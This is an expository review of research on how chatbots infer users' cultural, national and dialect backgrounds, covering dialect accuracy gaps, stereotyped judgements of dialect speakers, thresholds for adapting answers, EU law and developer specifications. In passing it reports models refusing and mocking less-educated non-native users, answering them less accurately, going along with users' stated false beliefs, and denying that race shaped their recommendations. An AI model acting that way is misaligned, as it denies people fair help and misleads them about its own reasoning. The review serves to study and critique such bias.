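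There is very little direct evidence on how accurately chatbots infer the backgrounds of people who belong to more than one culture. Studies often leave these people out so that the groups they compare are distinct. Kantharuban and colleagues, for instance, limited their work on race to Americans "who can be easily racially categorized".

Research on migrants has mostly examined what they use chatbots for. In *Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI* (2026), Nourian, Callis and colleagues surveyed 60 students and interviewed 14. They recruited only students who had never studied in another foreign country, which excluded some of those with the most mixed backgrounds. The students valued chatbots for immediate practical problems but worried about privacy, especially where their data might affect their visas. Some of the people whose background a model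 is most likely to infer wrongly from cues therefore have a good reason not to state it.

*OLA* (2026) examined 335 real conversations in which users mixed Korean and English. Users specified the reply language in only 45 of them, so the chatbot had to infer it in the other 290.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?*, tested whether models use earlier conversation to choose which language to reply in. They invented bilingual users who differed in their first language and in how well they spoke their second, then asked the same mixed-language question after different conversation histories. By their standard, users without native-level command of their second language should get a reply mainly in their first.

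EXAONE 3.5, a Korean model with 7.8 billion parameters, mostly replied in the language of the latest question. Its replies met the standard 2 percent of the time when English speakers with limited Korean asked mainly in Korean, and 19 percent of the time when Korean speakers with limited English asked mainly in English. Qwen3.5 9B also followed the language of the latest question.

The standard is debatable, since only 71 percent of the replies that 25 Korean–English bilinguals chose as suitable for the same kinds of user met it. The model still did far worse, which shows that a model can overlook strong evidence about a user in favour of their last message. But the study measured only the language of the reply, so it doesn't show which country the models inferred these users were from.

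In *Don't Box Me In*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose describing each user as a weighted mixture of national profiles instead of assigning them a single culture. Each profile consists of a country's scores on Hofstede's six dimensions. After every message, the system updates the weights by Bayes's rule, using priors and likelihoods from a language model. It takes the weighted average of the profiles and adjusts it to the style of the current message.

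A mixture suits bicultural users better than a single label, but it can be ambiguous. Equal weights for Korea and the United States could mean that the user belongs to both cultures, or that the system can't tell which one is right. Averaging is also a questionable way to combine cultures. Someone who is blunt with American colleagues and deferential to Korean grandparents isn't moderately blunt with everyone, although the adjustment for each message may partly allow for this.

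The system raised Qwen2.5 7B's overall score on a test of social skills from 3.56 to 3.80, slightly above the best competing method's 3.75. That test uses invented characters in role-played scenes, and a second test has questions about emotions in seven languages. Neither test measures whether the mixtures match the backgrounds of real bicultural people.

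## Unequal answers to speakers of different dialects

A dialect can suggest where a user is from, but it also changes the words that a model has to understand. Suppose someone in Singapore asks, "This laptop can claim tax or not?", meaning "Is this laptop tax-deductible?" If the answer is worse than a speaker of standard English would get, there are three likely explanations:

- *Misunderstanding*: the model doesn't work out what the question means.
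- *Style*: the model understands the question but gives a simpler or less careful answer because the wording is informal.
- *Inference about the speaker*: the model takes the user for a Singaporean, or for someone with little education, and answers accordingly.

Inferring the user's background can also improve the answer, since this user probably needs Singapore's tax rules. The explanations call for different remedies. Training a model on more Singaporean English should reduce misunderstanding, but may do nothing about an assumption that the speaker is uneducated.

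Researchers can partly tell the explanations apart. If a model does worse when users state their background but ask the question in standard English, the wording of the question can't be the cause. If clumsy English that belongs to no particular group has the same effect as a dialect, the model may not have inferred anything about the user's group.

### Questions with one right answer

In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) rewrote three multiple-choice tests in six varieties of English. They used a program that applies documented grammatical rules, so that "She is always studying" becomes "She always be studying" in African American English. They changed only the questions and left the answers in standard English. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that people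 typed into Google, and MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects.

| | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, standard American English | 71.3 | 85.4 | 87.7 |
| BoolQ, African American English | 67.7 | 82.6 | 85.8 |
| BoolQ, Indian English | 68.1 | 81.2 | 85.4 |
| BoolQ, Singaporean English | 66.5 | 79.8 | 84.6 |
| MMLU, standard American English | 34.1 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
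| MMLU, African American English | 34.2 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| MMLU, Indian English | 34.7 | 59.4 | 68.8 |
| MMLU, Singaporean English | 34.1 | 58.5 | 68.7 |

Most of the losses are between two and six percentage points. On the third test, which covers school science, none of the three models lost more than 2.6 points.

The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 20 percent, exaggerates the effect of dialect because it counts only the questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. Gemma lost 21.6 percent of those MMLU questions in Singaporean English, yet its overall accuracy didn't change, so it must have gained about as many correct answers as it lost. Guessing among four options would score about 25 percent, so a model that scores 34 percent is evidently guessing much of the time. Any rewording will turn some of its lucky guesses into wrong answers.

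Pan and colleagues also applied the grammatical rules one at a time. Three caused much of the drop in performance: using "it" for "there", dropping "is" or "are", and replacing "you" with "y'all". On questions where one of these rules applied, that rule alone produced at least 45 percent of the drop seen with the full dialect. Using "it" for "there" can make a question ambiguous, which suggests that the models misunderstood it. "Y'all" hardly changes the meaning, so its effect is harder to explain as misunderstanding.

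Pan and colleagues cite research in which a significant gap remained even after the model first rewrote the question in standard English. One likely reason is that a model that misreads a question will also rewrite it wrongly.

Other tests give more mixed results. *EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite 12 tests in five varieties of English. When DeepSeek-V3 answered school maths problems directly, it got 60 percent right in Indian English and 89 percent in standard English. When it reasoned in writing first, the scores were 87 and 90 percent. Reasoning gives a model a chance to work out what a question means, so the smaller gap is consistent with the model having misunderstood the questions when it answered directly. But on a second arithmetic test the gap was less than two points even without reasoning, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly better on the maths problems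 in Indian English than in standard English.

DeepSeek-V3's largest drop in Indian English, from 88 to 54 percent, was on puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to. These puzzles depend on exact wording, so rewriting them in Indian English may have spoiled some of them.

These models are all old, but newer ones still have the problem. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested six frontier models on 100 questions about Nigerian statistics in each of five languages. The models were most accurate in English, followed by Nigerian Pidgin (an English-based language), then Hausa and Igbo, and finally Yorùbá. This order matches the amount of web text in each language.

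*Lost in the Request* (2026) examined assistants that search a user's email and act on what they find. The assistants did worse on all three tests when the request was in a dialect, and the drop in performance remained even when they had retrieved the right email. The most capable model's results changed significantly in more conditions than any other model's. However, the study deliberately tested a worst case by using dialect features as densely as possible.

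The problem also occurs beyond English. In *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) divided each model's performance on Japanese dialects by its performance on standard Japanese. Speech models tended to score higher on this ratio when the text models they were built on did. Training the speech models on dialect data improved their scores, as we would expect if part of the problem is that models don't understand the words.

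### Less fluent requests

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, came closer to isolating style. They took requests that real users had written in Chinese, mostly for help with writing, and had a model translate each into English at several levels of fluency. They set the quality of content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation) on separate four-point scales. 34 open models responded to 5,000 of these requests, and a judge model rated the responses from 1 to 5, using a good translation as the reference for what the user wanted.

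A one-point improvement on one of the fluency scales was associated with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in response quality. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. The models seldom copied spelling mistakes, but their responses tended to share a request's poor organisation and narrow vocabulary.

The study shows that wording can lower answer quality even when users don't state their background. It doesn't show that style alone is responsible. The content scale, which measures how fully the writer develops an idea, had one of the larger effects, and a vague request gives a model less information regardless of how it reacts to style. The models could also have inferred that the writer was not a native speaker.

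### What models associate with a dialect

The best-known research on dialect concerns what models assume about the people who speak it. In 2024, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and rate the speakers. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American English and standard American English, and compared how likely each made an adjective such as "lazy". One can write the comparison as

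q = log P(adjective | dialect) − log P(adjective | standard)

A positive q means the dialect makes the adjective more likely. For example, a q of 0.18 means it is about 20 percent more likely.

The adjectives that the models associated most with African American English included "dirty", "lazy" and "ignorant". When Hofmann and colleagues asked explicitly about African Americans, GPT-4's top adjectives were all positive. In hypothetical decisions, models gave speakers of the dialect less prestigious jobs and sentenced them to death for murder more often. The researchers tested whether a general bias against dialects or against any departure from standard English could explain the results, and concluded that neither could do so adequately.

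The models in that study are now mainly of historical interest. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and a small GPT model on 2,019 pairs of tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. Given one tweet at a time, they rated the African American English versions less favourably, but most differences were small to moderate. Given both versions together, they generally showed a wider gap, which grew by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3.

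Ratings of single tweets differed most for articulateness, incoherence and unsophistication, which are partly judgements about language. Ratings for determination were almost the same. This pattern is at least as consistent with a reaction to style as with a racial stereotype.

German dialects offer a comparison that does not involve the American history of race. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) paired 350 Wikipedia passages in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, with standard German translations. Ten models read each pair, labelled as the work of Writer A and Writer B, and assigned adjectives to one writer or the other. The bias score is 1 if the dialect writer gets every stereotypical adjective and the standard German writer gets every opposite, and 0 if there is no pattern.

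GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for "uneducated" and its synonyms. When models had to recommend one writer for a job such as farmworker and the other for a job such as psychiatrist, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91, meaning it made the stereotypical choice about 95 percent of the time. Larger models were generally more biased than smaller ones in the same family.

Bui and colleagues checked whether the models were reacting to text that looked wrong by replacing the dialect passage with standard German with about half the words corrupted. The bias was stronger against real dialect for every trait except friendliness, so errors alone don't explain it. But the models always compared two writers and had to tell them apart, a format that Kondapally and colleagues found makes bias larger, so the bias scores are probably higher than they would be if the models judged one writer at a time.

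The German study also found that naming the dialect usually increased bias more than using it, and Kondapally and colleagues found the same for two of their three models in side-by-side comparisons. Both groups contrast this with the favourable answers that Hofmann and colleagues got by naming African Americans. The results need not conflict, since developers may well have trained models to speak respectfully of Black people without training them to respect dialects.

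In these experiments, a model judges a speaker, as an employer's software might. The results don't show that a chatbot acts on the same associations when it answers that speaker's question about tax.

### Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin

Abdullah and Orji (2026) added nationality to this kind of test in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*. They gave ten open models 260 sentences in standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The models assessed the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or flatmate, and the researchers calculated q for words such as "reliable" and "dangerous".

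Compared with standard American English, African American English and Nigerian Pidgin made negative adjectives more likely, while Nigerian Standard English made them less likely. A bias against Nigerians alone would have made negative adjectives more likely for both Nigerian varieties. The researchers plausibly conclude that prestige matters separately from identity. However, the Nigerian Standard English sentences were formal and the American ones came from tweets, so the models may have favoured formal writing without recognising it as Nigerian.

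The researchers also say that models penalised Nigerian Standard English when judging neighbours and flatmates. They base this on an average over all the adjectives, in which a lower probability for "dangerous" counts against the speaker. Their separate figures show that negative adjectives became less likely in all three settings.

Some associations with Pidgin are hard to explain by style. Pidgin made "foreign" more than twice as likely as a description of a neighbour, and "corrupt" 68 percent more likely for a tenant. Other associations make little sense as stereotypes. Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely for a flatmate, and it increased the likelihood of "reliable" more than that of "unreliable" for a tenant. The average effects were only modestly larger than those of trivial changes, such as whether the person likes red or blue.

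One explanation is that the models are less familiar with Pidgin. Abdullah and Orji measured how unpredictable each variety was to the models and found a correlation of 0.92 with negative judgements. The correlation rests on only four points, one for each variety, so even a value this high could be due to chance.

### Saying who you are and sounding like it

Researchers can test whether a model's beliefs about a user affect its answers by varying the description of the user while keeping the question the same. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) put short user biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all answered fewer of the questions about misconceptions correctly when the biography described someone with little education or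 a non-native speaker of English.

Claude also declined to answer less educated non-native speakers about 11 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent when there was no biography. The researchers judged 44 percent of its refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking. The questions were the same for everyone, so the differences in the models' responses must have come from something in the biography, not from greater difficulty understanding the questions.

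Country mattered much less than education. When the biographies described highly educated people from the United States, Iran and China, GPT-4 and Llama 3 performed essentially the same across countries, and Claude did worse only for Iran. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies they generated are caricatures and may exaggerate the effect. All three models are also now several generations old.

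In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested whether stating an identity has the same effect as writing in a dialect associated with it. They had Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B complete the same 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia, on gender, race, religion and politics, under different instructions. Some instructions stated an identity, as in "I'm Singaporean Male and a Sales Executive". Others gave no biography but were written in African American English or Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English), as in "Eh, I need help with this leh".

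The researchers measured how closely each response matched the meaning of the original Wikipedia text. They also used a classifier to score how negatively each response portrayed its subject, then subtracted the original's score. The next table compares stated Black and Singaporean identities with a stated White identity, and the two dialects with a plain instruction in standard English. Both measures run roughly from 0 to 1 before the subtractions.

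| | Similarity to the original | Negative tone |
|---|---|---|
| Stated Black identity | −0.008 | −0.005 |
| African American English | −0.003 | +0.006 |
| Stated Singaporean identity | −0.010 | −0.008 |
| Singlish | +0.007 | +0.016 |

The tone was slightly less negative when users stated a Black or Singaporean identity, but slightly more negative when they used the dialect. If the models had inferred the identity from the dialect and treated it like a stated one, both should have shifted the tone in the same direction. So the models were probably responding at least partly to the dialects' style. Gemma also completed the task more often when the instruction was in dialect than when the user stated an identity.

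The differences are very small, and an answer less similar to Wikipedia can be just as accurate. The dialect results also depend on a single invented instruction for each variety. None was in casual standard English, so the results can't show whether the models responded to Singlish or to informality in general.

### Separating reading level from race

Tonneau and colleagues signaled users' race to language models through dialect, names, earlier conversations or explicit statements. Across 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and the law, they found that the type of cue affected answers more than the race it signaled. The changes in answers correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White users given the same type of cue, compared with 0.66 between different types of cue for the same race. Dialect differed most from the other types, with an average correlation of only 0.49.

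A correlation of 0.98 doesn't rule out unequal treatment. If a model recommended exactly 1,000 dollars less to every Black user, the correlation would still be 1, because correlation ignores a constant difference. So the researchers also compared average answers. Dialect and explicit statements often produced a gap between the groups, but names produced almost none. The result for names is consistent with the small differences that Neplenbroek and colleagues found in real conversations.

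Such a gap is hard to interpret because African American English both suggests the user's race and lowers the text's reading level. To separate the two, the researchers fitted an equation of this form for each model and subject:

answer = a + b × inferred race + c × signalled race + d × reading grade

Here *a* is a separate constant for each question, so the equation compares different versions of the same question. *Signalled race* is the race the researchers meant to convey, and *inferred race* is the model's guess when asked. *Reading grade* estimates the years of American schooling a reader needs, based on word and sentence length. A name can change the model's guess while barely changing the question's reading grade, whereas dialect can change both, so the equation can estimate the two effects separately.

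Reading grade predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and subject, and inferred race did so in seven. Signalled race had no significant effect of its own. GPT-5.2 recommended about $1,239 more to users it took to be Black than to those it took to be White, and $254 less for each additional reading grade, so a five-grade difference changed the recommendation by about as much as inferred race did. On health questions, one grade changed the chance of a "yes" by only half a percentage point.

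The small open model OLMo 2 is more direct evidence that dialect can affect a model's answers without any inference about race. When asked, it never identified a writer of African American English as Black, yet its answers to prompts in that dialect differed from its answers to prompts in standard English by 4 to 8 percent, a larger difference than for any other model.

Neither result settles what causes the gap. A model may represent something about a user that doesn't appear in its answer to a direct question. The reading grade depends only on length, so it misses most of a dialect's distinctive features, such as "done had" for "have had". Some other feature of the text, such as its formality, might affect both the model's guess about race and its answer.

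### From American race to national culture

Most of this evidence concerns race in the United States, and only some of it should apply to national culture. The finding that models misunderstand some dialects probably does, since Indian and Singaporean English generally reduced models' accuracy more than African American English did in the tests by Pan and colleagues. Different cues for the same group can probably also lead to different conclusions, so a researcher who used only Indian names could easily miss an effect of Indian English.

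Stereotypes generalize less well across dialects, because their content varies between groups. Abdullah and Orji found that the words a model linked to Pidgin were only weakly related to those it linked to African American English, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.39. The German results show that bias against a dialect doesn't depend on race, but they concern regions within one country.

Differences in answers by race were unjustified for the questions Tonneau and colleagues used, but a user's country often affects the right answer, as with the tax question from Singapore. Sometimes it is unclear whether the country should affect the answer.

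In *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick 20 restaurants from a list of 100 Indian and 100 American ones. Llama 3.1 70B picked 3.8 more Indian restaurants when the request was in Indian English, and 5.9 more when it mixed Hindi and English, than when it was in Southern American English. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models were the least sensitive to dialect, and the larger of the two showed no significant difference.

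Llama's picks were no less accurate, since every restaurant was on the list and no user had named a cuisine. But an Indian user who wanted a burger would have had fewer places to choose from than an American who made the same request.

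## What a model should do with an uncertain inference

Someone asks a chatbot, "What oven temperature gives roast potatoes a good colour?" The spelling suggests the user probably isn't American. Ovens in most of the other likely countries are marked in Celsius, but Canadians also write "colour", and many of their ovens use Fahrenheit. The model can't tell from this sentence alone where the user is, but it still has to reply.

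### Five possible replies

| Response | Example | Best case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt silently | "200 °C" | The cue is strong and a mistake does little harm | The user may not notice a mistake |
| Adapt and state the assumption | "200 °C, if your oven is in Celsius" | The user can see at once whether the assumption is right | Extra words, and offence if the assumption is personal |
| Give several answers | "200 °C (400 °F)" | There are few possibilities and each answer is short | A long list hides the answer the user needs |
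| Ask | "Is your oven in Celsius or Fahrenheit?" | The possible answers are long and very different | Delay, and the user has to reveal something |
| Ignore the cue | "400 °F", whoever is asking | Background should make no difference | The default suits some users better than others |

For the potatoes, giving both temperatures is best, since it adds only a few characters and requires no guess. Covering every possibility works less well when an Austrian asks in German how much notice a landlord must give, because the rules for Germany, Austria and Switzerland might take a paragraph each. If the model describes only the German rules without saying so, the answer will look right to the Austrian. Opening with "Under German law" would reveal the mistake. Stating the assumption is therefore most useful where users couldn't otherwise tell that the model had guessed wrong.

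A model can state an assumption without labelling the user. "If your oven is in Celsius" mentions only the fact the answer depends on, whereas "since you're British" would be wrong for an Australian even though the temperature was right. Similarly, asking "Which country is the flat in?" is less intrusive than asking "Where are you from?", and the answer identifies the right law for a Pole who rents in Dublin.

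Asking is a poor choice when time matters or nobody is there to reply. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, points out that a model used through its programming interface can't know whether it has an end user.

A model should ignore the cue when two equally qualified engineers ask what salary to request. In the potato example, ignoring the cue only replaces a guess based on evidence with the model's usual guess.

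### When a guess is good enough

A simple calculation shows how sure a model should be before it adapts silently. It is an illustration, because nobody can measure the quantities exactly. Give a neutral answer, such as one that covers every likely country, the value 0. Suppose that an answer fitted to the right background is better than the neutral one by g, that an answer fitted to the wrong background is worse by l, and that the model's guess is right with probability p. On average, silent adaptation is then worth

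pg − (1 − p)l

This is more than 0, and so better than the neutral answer, when

p > l/(g + l)

| Loss from a wrong answer, compared with the gain from a fitting one | Probability needed |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 |
| Twice as large | 0.67 |
| 10 times as large | 0.91 |
| 100 times as large | 0.99 |

Choosing the right units saves the user a conversion, while choosing the wrong ones adds one. Both effects are small, so a model that is right more than half the time helps on balance. The invented user who wrote "fortnight" had a 0.57 probability of being Indian, which is just enough to justify giving prices in rupees if the right currency does as much good as the wrong one does harm. If the wrong currency does twice as much harm, 0.57 is too low.

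Of the users the invented chatbot labelled as Irish, 49 percent were Irish, so it shouldn't act on that label without saying so, even to choose units of measurement. After a user mentions a "hot press", the probability that they are Irish rises to 95 percent, and adapting is worthwhile unless the harm from a wrong guess is more than about 19 times the benefit of a right one.

Emergency numbers are different because a neutral answer is nearly as good as a fitting one. "Call 112 in the EU or 911 in Canada" takes a second longer to read than "Call 112", so g is tiny, while a wrong number could delay help by minutes. If l is 100 times g, the model needs to be more than 99 percent sure. If 95 percent of the people who ask in French were in countries where 112 works, that would be enough for choosing units, but not for giving a single emergency number.

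The model also has to estimate the probability of the fact its answer depends on. The right emergency number depends on where the user is now. The word "lakh" raised the probability that the user was Indian to 0.993, but if one in ten such Indian users lives outside India, the probability that this one is in India is only about 0.89.

Stating the assumption reduces the average loss from a wrong inference, because some users will notice the mistake. If nine in ten notice in time and lose nothing, an average loss of 100 times the gain falls to 10 times, and the inference needs to be only 91% likely to be right, rather than 99%. "Call 112 if you're in Europe" would then be acceptable for the French speaker, though in an emergency fewer than nine in ten people may read carefully enough to notice.

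Asking can be added to the calculation too. If a question costs the user a and always leads to a fitting answer, it is worth g − a, which beats silent adaptation when

(1 − p)(g + l) > a

If a model is 90 percent sure which units a user wants, and g and l both equal 1, the left side is 0.2, so a question is worth asking only if its burden on the user is less than a fifth of the benefit of using the right unit. Few questions meet that standard. For tax advice, at the same confidence, a mistake might do 20 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which makes the left side 2.1. Asking would then be better than guessing silently even if the burden of the question cancelled the whole benefit of a right answer.

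All this assumes the model's probabilities are accurate, so that when it is 90 percent sure, it is right 90 percent of the time. A model that leans towards common groups, as Kimi K2.6 did, may be too sure that a user belongs to one of them.

The calculation also averages over users, so it hides which users the mistakes affect, such as Hondurans whom a model treats as Mexican because they write in Spanish. A developer could correct for this by giving extra weight to mistakes that repeatedly affect the same people. How much extra weight to give them is a moral question that the formula can't answer.

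### Three moral questions

Jin and colleagues propose three questions for judging whether a model should personalise at all, each based on a school of moral philosophy:

- *Consequences*: Does the personalised answer do more good than the general one, to whom, and over what period?
- *Rules*: Does using this background for this purpose break any law or regulation, for example on privacy or discrimination?
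- *Consent*: After a discussion across the community, do people find the practice acceptable, and have users been told about it and asked?

The consequences extend to people other than the user. In one experiment by Jin and colleagues, users stated a false belief, such as that the earth is flat, and then asked about something else, such as whether vaccination causes autism. Stating the false belief lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 7 percentage points from 89 percent, and that of the Llama 2 and Vicuna models by about 8 to 9 points. Users may like answers that fit their beliefs, but other people are worse off if more of the public is misinformed. These users stated their beliefs outright, so the experiment provides little evidence about implicit cues.

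Jin and colleagues count a model as misaligned if it lacks a desirable form of personalisation or has an undesirable one. It can be hard to tell which kind a model has. To test for an undesirable kind, they checked whether seven models wrote worse essays when the essay question was in African American English or imitated a learner's English. They reported a difference only for Alpaca. But six of the seven models, including GPT-4, meet their stated criterion for a difference, which is a p-value below 0.017 in any of the three comparisons between styles. The differences went in both directions, so they don't show a consistent disadvantage for either group.

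Ethnicity is a harder case for the three questions than spelling. Suppose Priya, the Briton with Indian grandparents, asks a chatbot whether her body mass index is healthy. British health guidance uses lower thresholds for people of South Asian background because they tend to develop diabetes at lower weights. A model that inferred Priya's ethnicity from her name could give her the right threshold, which might benefit her a great deal.

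A personalised answer does Priya more good than a general answer that gives only the standard threshold. But a general answer can give both thresholds and say whom each is for. Priya then gets everything she needs without the model guessing her ethnicity, and so does a woman of South Asian background called Sarah, whom a guess based on names would have missed. Compared with that answer, guessing saves Priya from reading one sentence and risks misleading other users. For this question, the consequences hardly justify the inference, even before one considers law or consent.

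Storing the inference changes the assessment. Jin and colleagues ask whether the inferred background stays within the conversation or is kept afterwards, and who else could access it. A guess about Priya's ethnicity that helps with one health question could later influence what the chatbot tells her about jobs or housing, where it has no proper use.

The three answers can also conflict, and Jin and colleagues don't rank them. They recommend deciding case by case and developing guidelines with the community. But members of the community may disagree. Most users might accept guesses based on names because the guesses are mostly right about them, while the people who are regularly misidentified object.

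### Inferred origin in EU law

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), prohibits processing personal data "revealing racial or ethnic origin" unless one of its exceptions applies.

The prohibition also covers what can be inferred about people from other information. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian law that required some people to publish their partners' names online. The court held that the prohibition applied because a partner's name can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, another protected category. The same reasoning should cover a company that deduces a user's ethnic origin from a surname or a religious festival.

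A wrong guess about a user's ethnicity may be just as unlawful as a correct one. In a 2023 case about Meta's collection of data from other websites, the court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company intended to obtain it.

But in 2017, in a discrimination case brought by a Danish citizen born in Bosnia, the court held that a person's country of birth isn't enough by itself to establish their ethnic origin. Although that case was about a different law, it suggests that a model can infer which country's units or tax rules a user needs without inferring anything the GDPR protects in this way. The inference about Priya comes much closer to being one about ethnic origin. It is less clear how the law treats a guess that exists only for a moment in a model's activations, without anyone reading it or any system storing it.

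One exception is explicit consent, which connects the law to Jin and colleagues' third question. A chatbot could explain that some health thresholds depend on family background and ask whether the user would like to say more. Silent adaptation can't meet this condition, because users can't explicitly agree to an inference they don't know about.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a new exception for companies that develop or operate AI systems and whose data contain sensitive information despite their efforts to keep it out. Companies would have to remove such information when they found it or, if removal took disproportionate effort, prevent the system from using it to produce outputs. The exception would therefore make it easier to train a model on text that happens to reveal people's ethnicity, but it would not permit a chatbot to adapt its answers to a user's inferred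 ethnicity.

### What users want

There is little direct evidence about which of the five responses people prefer, and some of what users have said conflicts. Young adults of colour who used chatbots for mental health support found it laborious to keep explaining their backgrounds, which is a reason to ask less. The international students whom Nourian and colleagues interviewed worried about what happens to their data, which is a reason to infer and store less. A chatbot that neither asked nor inferred would have to rely on answers that cover several cases.

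There is even less evidence about bicultural users. In the study by Jang and colleagues, Korean–English bilinguals judged which language a reply should be in, but their choices don't show whether they would rather have a chatbot guess which country they mean or ask them.

The closest thing to a trial is a study of personalisation in general. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The Google DeepMind researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the chatbot. One had access to the previous days' conversations, one had a summary of a long questionnaire the participant had filled in beforehand, and one had no information about the participant.

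Participants rated the two personalised versions as clearly more tailored to them, but not as more useful, competent or appropriate. They didn't find these versions creepier either. So people noticed the personalisation but didn't value the chatbot more for it, at least in conversations about relationships, where they could explain the relevant facts themselves.

After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice, by about 0.35 to 0.4 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know things about a stranger may come across as presumptuous. If so, this is a reason not to openly assume a user's culture in a first conversation.

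But the explanation doesn't fit the memory version, which had nothing to remember on the first day yet showed almost the same drop. As Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, both personalised versions also had instructions on how to personalise, and these may have caused the drop by changing how the chatbot wrote.

The difference shrank over the week for people who had filled in the questionnaire. The researchers say this group caught up, but its extra gain of 0.05 points per session would close only about half of the original 0.39-point gap by the fifth day.

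The trial used only facts that participants had supplied, and the model was instructed not to speculate beyond them. Users could well react worse to guesses, since a user who has given a fact knows where the chatbot got it. Akbulut and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Kirk and colleagues, in which users preferred models trained on their own past choices to models without personalisation and to models that were only given information about the user in the prompt. None of these experiments compared a silent guess with a stated assumption or a clarifying question.

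### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version organises its guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. The spec describes how OpenAI's models should behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that they don't yet fully do so.

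The new version includes a section on using context, meaning what a model knows from earlier conversations, stored memories, files and other tools. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, summarises several rules that bear on cultural background:

- A model should distinguish what a user has said from what it has inferred.
- Preferences inferred from context should never override explicit instructions of equal or higher authority.
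- When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, the model should disclose its assumption or ask.
- If users ask how the model used context, it should answer fully and accurately.

Under the first two rules, a chatbot shouldn't treat a letter from a user's Nigerian neighbour as evidence that the user is Nigerian, and it should stop suggesting kimchi stew to someone who has asked for food that isn't Korean. Models have been bad at following the last rule, often denying that a user's race influenced their recommendations when it apparently had.

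The Spec also states that a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". As Cornelißen explains, the model should weigh the benefit against risks such as outdated information, misinterpretation and the wrong audience. In one example, a user has told the chatbot that she is pregnant, and a message it drafts to her colleagues mustn't reveal this. By the same logic, a letter to a landlord shouldn't mention where the tenant comes from just because the chatbot remembers it.

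Adapting silently is still allowed in many cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that models should work information about the user into answers silently or naturally where possible, and should cover the readings of an ambiguous question if they can. Guidelines, the lowest level of rules, are still weak defaults that a model can set aside without an explicit instruction. In the 2025 version of the spec, OpenAI gave contextual cues, background knowledge and the user's history as possible reasons for setting them aside.

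Together, these rules allow all five responses and make the choice depend mainly on how unclear or sensitive the case is and how serious a mistake would be. This is close to the threshold calculation, but without numbers. The rules are clear at the extremes: a model should ask before sending a payment to changed bank details, one of the Spec's examples, but needn't ask before giving an oven temperature. They give less help with cases in between, such as career advice for a user who is probably Indian. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they don't teach a model how to make difficult decisions.

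A separate OpenAI policy limits how far answers may vary between countries. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes plans for national versions of its products, beginning with a pilot for students in Estonia. In ChatGPT, localisation may affect language or tone but may not change "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a country's law requires the company to omit something, the reply must indicate what kind of information is missing and why.

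That is best read as applying only to answers to the same question. A model can still tell a Briton that a football is round and an American that it is brown, or give them different emergency numbers, because they are asking different questions. Whether alcohol causes cancer is the same question everywhere, so the answer shouldn't change with the user's country, even if the way of discussing it does.

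*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should think and behave, relies more on judgement than on detailed rules. It warns against unfounded assumptions about a user's age when the evidence is indirect or inconclusive. It also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the response that would be best across the whole group. The people asking about the potatoes could be British, Australian, Indian or Canadian, and "200 °C (400 °F)" suits them all. The exercise also favours naming the country whose law the answer to the Austrian tenant describes, because some of the people who send that question in German will be in Vienna or Zurich.
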